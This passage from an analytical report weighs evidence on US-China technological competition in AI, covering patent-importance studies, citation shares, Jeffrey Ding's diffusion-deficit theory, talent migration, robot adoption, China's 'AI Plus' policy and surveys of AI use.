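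*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) introduced textual importance, which scores a patent highly if its wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. This is sensible, since an influential invention should be new and have followers. But a wave of subsidised imitations would also raise the scores of the patents they imitate. The results depend, too, on how researchers define a breakthrough. In one version, Lerner and colleagues counted the top tenth of patents in each country, so a tenth of Chinese patents qualify regardless of quality. Another version pools the two countries' patents, and only that version shows which country has more breakthroughs.

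Boeing and colleagues also analyzed the text of patents, but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They converted the summary of every Chinese invention application from 1985 to 2019 into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to calculate how similar any two patents are. They then tried two definitions of a patent's importance.

In the February 2024 version, a patent's importance was its average similarity to patents from the next three years minus its average similarity to patents from the previous three. Average importance fell from 2002 to 2010 and then recovered. In the May 2025 version, a patent was important if it helped to explain the direction in which its own narrow field moved. This measure averages close to zero every year by design, so the researchers tracked only the patents with positive scores. Their importance declined, with no recovery after 2010. The team and the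 patents were the same in both versions, so the new definition probably explains the different result.

Under the newer definition, a patent scores lower when its field has many patents, because each one explains less of where the field is going. The average patent had about 100 others in its narrow class in 2005 and about seven times as many by 2019, so the surge in filing caused some of the measured decline. Boeing and colleagues also found a cause that is harder to dismiss, which is that the content of Chinese patents was changing more slowly from year to year.

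Boeing and colleagues found both trends in American patents as well, going back to 1976. In 2010, Chinese patenting was about as innovative, on their measure, as American patenting had been in the mid-1990s. Finding the trends in both countries removes much of the conflict with Lerner and colleagues, who compared China with the United States. If quality falls in both countries, Chinese patents can get worse over time without getting worse relative to American ones. The studies also cover different patents, since Boeing and colleagues looked at all technologies and Lerner and colleagues at the critical ones.

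The United States has a clearer lead in patent citations than in measures based on patent text. According to Stanford HAI, American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. The survey contrasts this with the much lower American share of grants in 2024, but that comparison is unfair to China. The American share of grants was still 42.8% in 2015, so American patents, like American papers, have the advantage of being older on average.

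A better comparison follows patents for up to ten years after publication, so differences in age matter much less. By the end of that period, 19% of American AI patents and 44% of Chinese ones remain uncited. But inventors, like authors of papers, tend to cite work from their own country, and Chinese inventors cite little, so a Chinese patent would be less likely to be cited than an equally good American one. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

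Dan Wang, a China analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, doubts that the patent numbers deserve much trust. Wang told Osmonbekov that few Chinese university patents become products and few are filed overseas, but gave no figures. Wang expects China to catch up in patent indicators but not in "overall technological leadership". If the objection is right, it matters more for China than for the United States, because universities file 27% of Chinese patents in the critical technologies and only 3.3% of American ones. It doesn't apply to patents from private companies, which file more than half of the Chinese total.

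Chen and Esposito support the point about foreign filing, at least for patents in general. Only about 1% of Chinese patents have a counterpart at the US or European office. Filing abroad costs money, so an owner who does it presumably expects the invention to earn something there. Foreign filing therefore measures plans to sell or license abroad as much as it measures quality. A Chinese company whose customers are all in China has little reason to patent even an excellent invention in the US.

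None of these measures directly shows what patents do for their owners. Boeing and colleagues came closest, by matching patents to the output and productivity of Chinese industrial firms between 1998 and 2007. Each extra patent in the top 2% by importance was associated with about 0.4% higher productivity. Having any patents at all was also associated with higher productivity. But once the researchers controlled for important and highly cited patents, a larger stock of active patents was associated with no gain, and in most of their estimates with slightly lower productivity. These are correlations from before the AI boom, and the link between important patents and productivity weakens when each firm is compared only with itself over time. Still, the number of patents was a poor guide to these firms' performance, and the patents' importance was a better one.

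## Talent and adoption

Ding proposes judging a country by how widely it can use a technology, regardless of who invented it. He separates innovation capacity, the ability to be first with new technology, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread new technology through an economy. Papers and patents measure innovation capacity. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that when a rising country's diffusion capacity lags well behind its innovation capacity, innovation measures alone give a misleading picture of its long-run growth. He calls this gap a diffusion deficit and thinks China has one.

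The distinction matters most for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and find uses across the whole economy. Ding explains in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that their benefits depend on further changes by the people who adopt them. Electricity, for example, raised productivity once factories had reorganised around it. Ding expects AI to follow the same course. If it does, most of the gains will come from ordinary businesses, few of which publish papers or file AI patents.

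Ding accepts that innovation capacity and diffusion capacity usually go together. A country that invents something has a head start in using it, and foreign methods are hard to copy without their developers' know-how. Papers and patents are therefore some evidence of diffusion capacity too, except in a country where the two capacities differ.

Ding's historical example of an exception is the Soviet Union. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, he recounts that by 1970 it led the world in research spending as a share of national product and was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Soviet engineers pioneered continuous casting, which turns molten steel into slabs without first making ingots. Yet in 1980 the Soviet Union made only 10.7% of its steel that way, while Japan made 59%. In a comparison of countries across nine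 technologies, the Soviet Union was the most successful at pioneering them and the least successful at adopting them.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews of Ding's book. In it, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask for a clearer account of which institutions spread technology, so that nobody has to infer good institutions from the fact that a technology spread. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory is little use for policy if nobody can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can spot them early, for example by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. He therefore finds patents informative about a technology's range of uses, but not about a country's strength.

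### Ding's tests

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) tested his claim on the 2020 Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries. He sorted its indicators into innovation, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and diffusion, such as links between universities and businesses. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

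China's average rank is 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion, a gap of 33 places. The United States has a gap of 15 places, with average ranks of 11.9 and 26.9. Some of the gap common to both countries may come from the choice of indicators. A measure based on a country's three best universities favours large countries, because they have more universities to pick from, while a measure of how closely typical firms work with universities doesn't. Only the 18 places by which China's gap exceeds the US gap are evidence of a specifically Chinese deficit.

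Ding sorted the indicators himself, and another analyst might sort some of them differently. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between countries. The countries ranked 15th and 45th could have nearly the same score if many countries are bunched together. One very bad rank can also distort an average. With ten indicators, a rank of 120 instead of 20 moves the average by ten places. China is also much poorer than the United States, and poorer countries tend to have less digital equipment per person, so an average rank of 47 may be respectable for a middle-income country. Chinese firms would still have a lot of catching up to do, but this could let them grow quickly, an advantage that Ding himself mentions.

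His other tests compare the two countries more directly, but most of the data are old:

| Measure | Data from | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms' adoption of cloud computing | 2018 | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| AI papers written jointly by universities and companies | 2015–2019 | less than half the US number | most in the world |
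| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

The 2020 index and every figure in the table predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They can show that China entered the generative AI period with a weaker base, but not how quickly Chinese firms have adopted AI since. Cloud computing is a relevant part of that base because many firms access AI models through it.

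In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (May 2026), Ding writes that China's cloud adoption rate across all businesses is half the US rate. He gives no date for the figure, which is close to the 2018 figure in his testimony. If it is the same comparison, the data are eight years old.

There is better evidence on why adoption was slow. Ding points out that data rules and internet censorship kept small Chinese businesses from using foreign cloud services, and that state-owned companies worried about the security of sharing their data. A better model does not remove these obstacles.

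### Broad talent and elite talent

In assessing diffusion, Ding gives less weight to a country's best researchers than to the number of people who can do adequate AI engineering. In a mid-2026 UBS interview, he described the baseline as a developer who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's own data and build a working demonstration for a company. A furniture maker, for example, benefits more from a large supply of such developers than from a few famous scientists.

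His main measure of this breadth is the university count in the table, where the United States leads by more than five to one. A university qualifies if it employs a researcher who has published a paper at a leading AI conference. This measure also depends on publications, but unlike a national total of papers, it counts Tsinghua University in Beijing only once, however many papers its researchers publish. A few very productive institutions therefore can't inflate China's figure.

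The count is still a loose proxy for what Ding wants to know. A teacher with no conference papers can train the developer he describes, and a university with one published researcher may teach AI to very few students. It also ignores the size of each university. It seems safe to conclude that AI research was spread across many more American universities than Chinese ones in 2021, but the count doesn't show that the United States was training five times as many competent engineers.

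Other evidence is broadly consistent with the university count. Ding cites an estimate that China has less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and a report from China's human resources ministry that the country is short of five million AI workers. But a shortage depends on demand as well as supply, and if Chinese employers really wanted five million more AI workers, a lack of interest in AI was not holding them back. Baidu and Zhejiang University have raised the more specific concern that many Chinese universities lack the computing power and data students need for practice.

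China's education ministry approved an undergraduate AI major in 2018, and universities quickly adopted it. A student who started a four-year course that autumn would have graduated in 2022, after the period the university count covers. In testimony to a congressional commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) said it was too early for firm conclusions about these programmes. Several classes have since graduated, so a new count of people with usable skills would now be more informative than repeating the figures of 29 and 159.

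The American advantage in elite talent has depended heavily on people from China. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their papers therefore add to the American total, and a count by nationality would look quite different.

The Carnegie finding covers people who had already arrived, and far fewer are arriving now. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Fudan University describes the figure as a fall in net inflows, meaning arrivals minus departures. On that reading, the country still gains more researchers than it loses, but its annual net gain is only about a ninth of what it was at the 2017 peak. Together, the two findings suggest that the American lead in elite talent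 will erode slowly, because most of the people who built it have stayed and the effect of fewer arrivals accumulates over years.

Ding regards the loss of foreign talent as one of the main risks to the American position. He told UBS that access to software engineers from around the world was a decisive American advantage over Japan in computing, and that restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education could erode it. The students who don't come would include future ordinary engineers as well as future stars, so their absence would also weaken the country's ability to spread AI through its economy.

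### Is the deficit closing?

Ding's evidence is most clearly out of date on industrial robots. Based on reports from 2019 and 2020, he listed them among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, and he repeated the point in 2024. That year, according to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots, 54% of the world total, and the United States installed about 34,000.

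Total robot installations have the same weakness as paper counts, because they grow with the size of the country. China installed almost nine times as many robots as the United States, but it has roughly 100 million factory workers and the United States about 13 million, so both installed around three robots for every thousand workers. That rate is not slow for China, where wages are much lower and a robot therefore saves less money. Many industrial robots follow fixed programs and contain little AI, so the figures are better evidence that Chinese factories can adopt new technology in general than that they are using AI.

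China's government has also made diffusion an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council issued a directive on "AI Plus", a policy to bring AI into science, industry, farming, services, education, health care and government. *The AI Plus initiative*, a commentary by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, notes that the directive never mentions artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that many American companies say they are trying to build. Some of the directive's provisions address weaknesses that Ding named. It calls for AI teaching at every level of education, training for teachers, scalable cloud services, and incentives such as shares for skilled staff who join industrial firms.

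A directive may not produce useful adoption. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies have to reach small and medium-sized firms in many industries, and that market demand spreads them better than central planning does. Trivium China partly agrees, and adds that the large state-owned companies expected to lead adoption are poorly prepared. In a 2022 survey, only 4.5% of their executives said digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60% said their companies were at an early stage.

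A study, summarised by Harvard, of China's "diffusion-forward" strategy is more optimistic about the state's role. It describes how local governments quickly turn central targets into their own mandates. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to help bring it into the local car industry's supply chains. Such mandates can speed up adoption, but local governments also had patent targets, which led to many patent applications of doubtful worth. Officials who must show that local firms use AI may likewise end up with many installations that don't save anyone time.

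Chinese companies have also helped diffusion by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Luong sees a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve the models, which brings in more users.

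Free models lower the cost of adoption for small Chinese firms, and in 2024 Ding identified cost as one of the obstacles. But the number of derivatives is weak evidence of how many of those firms have adopted the models, because developers anywhere can make derivatives. When an American company builds its product on Qwen, Chinese innovation is spreading through the American economy. That may bring Alibaba influence and customers, but in Ding's terms it is evidence of American diffusion capacity.

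### Who uses AI more

Direct figures on AI use in the two countries are hard to compare. China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people in China, 42.8% of the population, had used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025. In the United States, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's survey for November 2025 found that 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind the United States in AI use.

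The Chinese percentage includes children and pensioners in its denominator, and the American one doesn't. About 22% of Chinese people are over 60. If none of them used AI, the share among younger people would be 42.8 / 0.78, or about 55%, the same as the American figure. Some older people do use AI, so 55% is too high, but excluding young children as well would raise the share. The figures therefore don't establish that either country is ahead.

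These figures are more informative about the trend. China's share rose by 25 percentage points in a year and America's by about 10. Even with the mismatched denominators, the apparent gap shrank from about 27 points to 12.

People also differ in how much they use AI, but a six-month total of users counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as an accountant who uses one all day. The Wire China reports that the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but adds that the reach of open models is hard to measure because people can download and adapt them.

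Whether Chinese or American businesses appear ahead in adopting AI depends on the survey question. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict each other, and says it is unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion. In one of these surveys, conducted in 2024 by the software company SAS, 83% of decision-makers in China and 65% in the United States said their organisations used generative AI, but 19% in China and 24% in the United States said they had fully implemented it.

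Ding gives such surveys almost no weight, because respondents interpret the question differently and embellish their answers. He prefers to look at job advertisements for AI skills and at how many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) each industry uses. These are sensible measures, but token use would need careful counting in China, where a firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without any AI company recording it. For the same reason, Ding's remark to UBS that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models is good evidence of weak revenue for Chinese AI companies but weaker evidence of low use.

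Weak demand could still hold China back. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) blame a cycle of low demand, excess capacity and falling prices. A firm that can't sell what it already makes has little reason to reorganise its production around AI.

Ding has not changed his mind. When UBS asked whether American or Chinese policy was doing more damage to AI adoption, he said the United States had "a much larger margin to fail" and that it would be "very surprising" for China to emerge as the leader in diffusion. He acknowledged that firms such as DeepSeek are exceptional, but said China still trails in cloud computing and in the basic digitisation of business records. He may well be right about small firms far from the big cities, whose use of AI is barely reflected in national user totals. His confidence warrants some caution, however, because in 2023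 he told the Senate that the American lead in AI should endure and quoted his own judgement that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months".

### How far the claim reaches

Even a large diffusion deficit would limit China's total economic power less than its productivity, the subject of Ding's theory, because total power also depends on size. In a review of Ding's book, David Kang points out that China has four times the American population and could match the American economy with a quarter of the American output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is still only about 65% as large as America's.

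The theory also describes change over long periods. Ding expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts this "diffusion marathon" with a sprint to artificial general intelligence. Ding acknowledges that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development and adoption. In that case, a short lead in innovation could matter a great deal before differences in diffusion became apparent.

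Ding has recently extended his argument to armed forces. He disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks, citing his finding that electricity changed militaries gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. His rankings and university counts don't test this separate historical argument. When he presented them to Congress in 2023, he said they bore mainly on a country's ability to sustain faster economic growth than its rivals. He accepted that it may be right to put measures of innovation first when assessing military power, prestige and control over supply chains.
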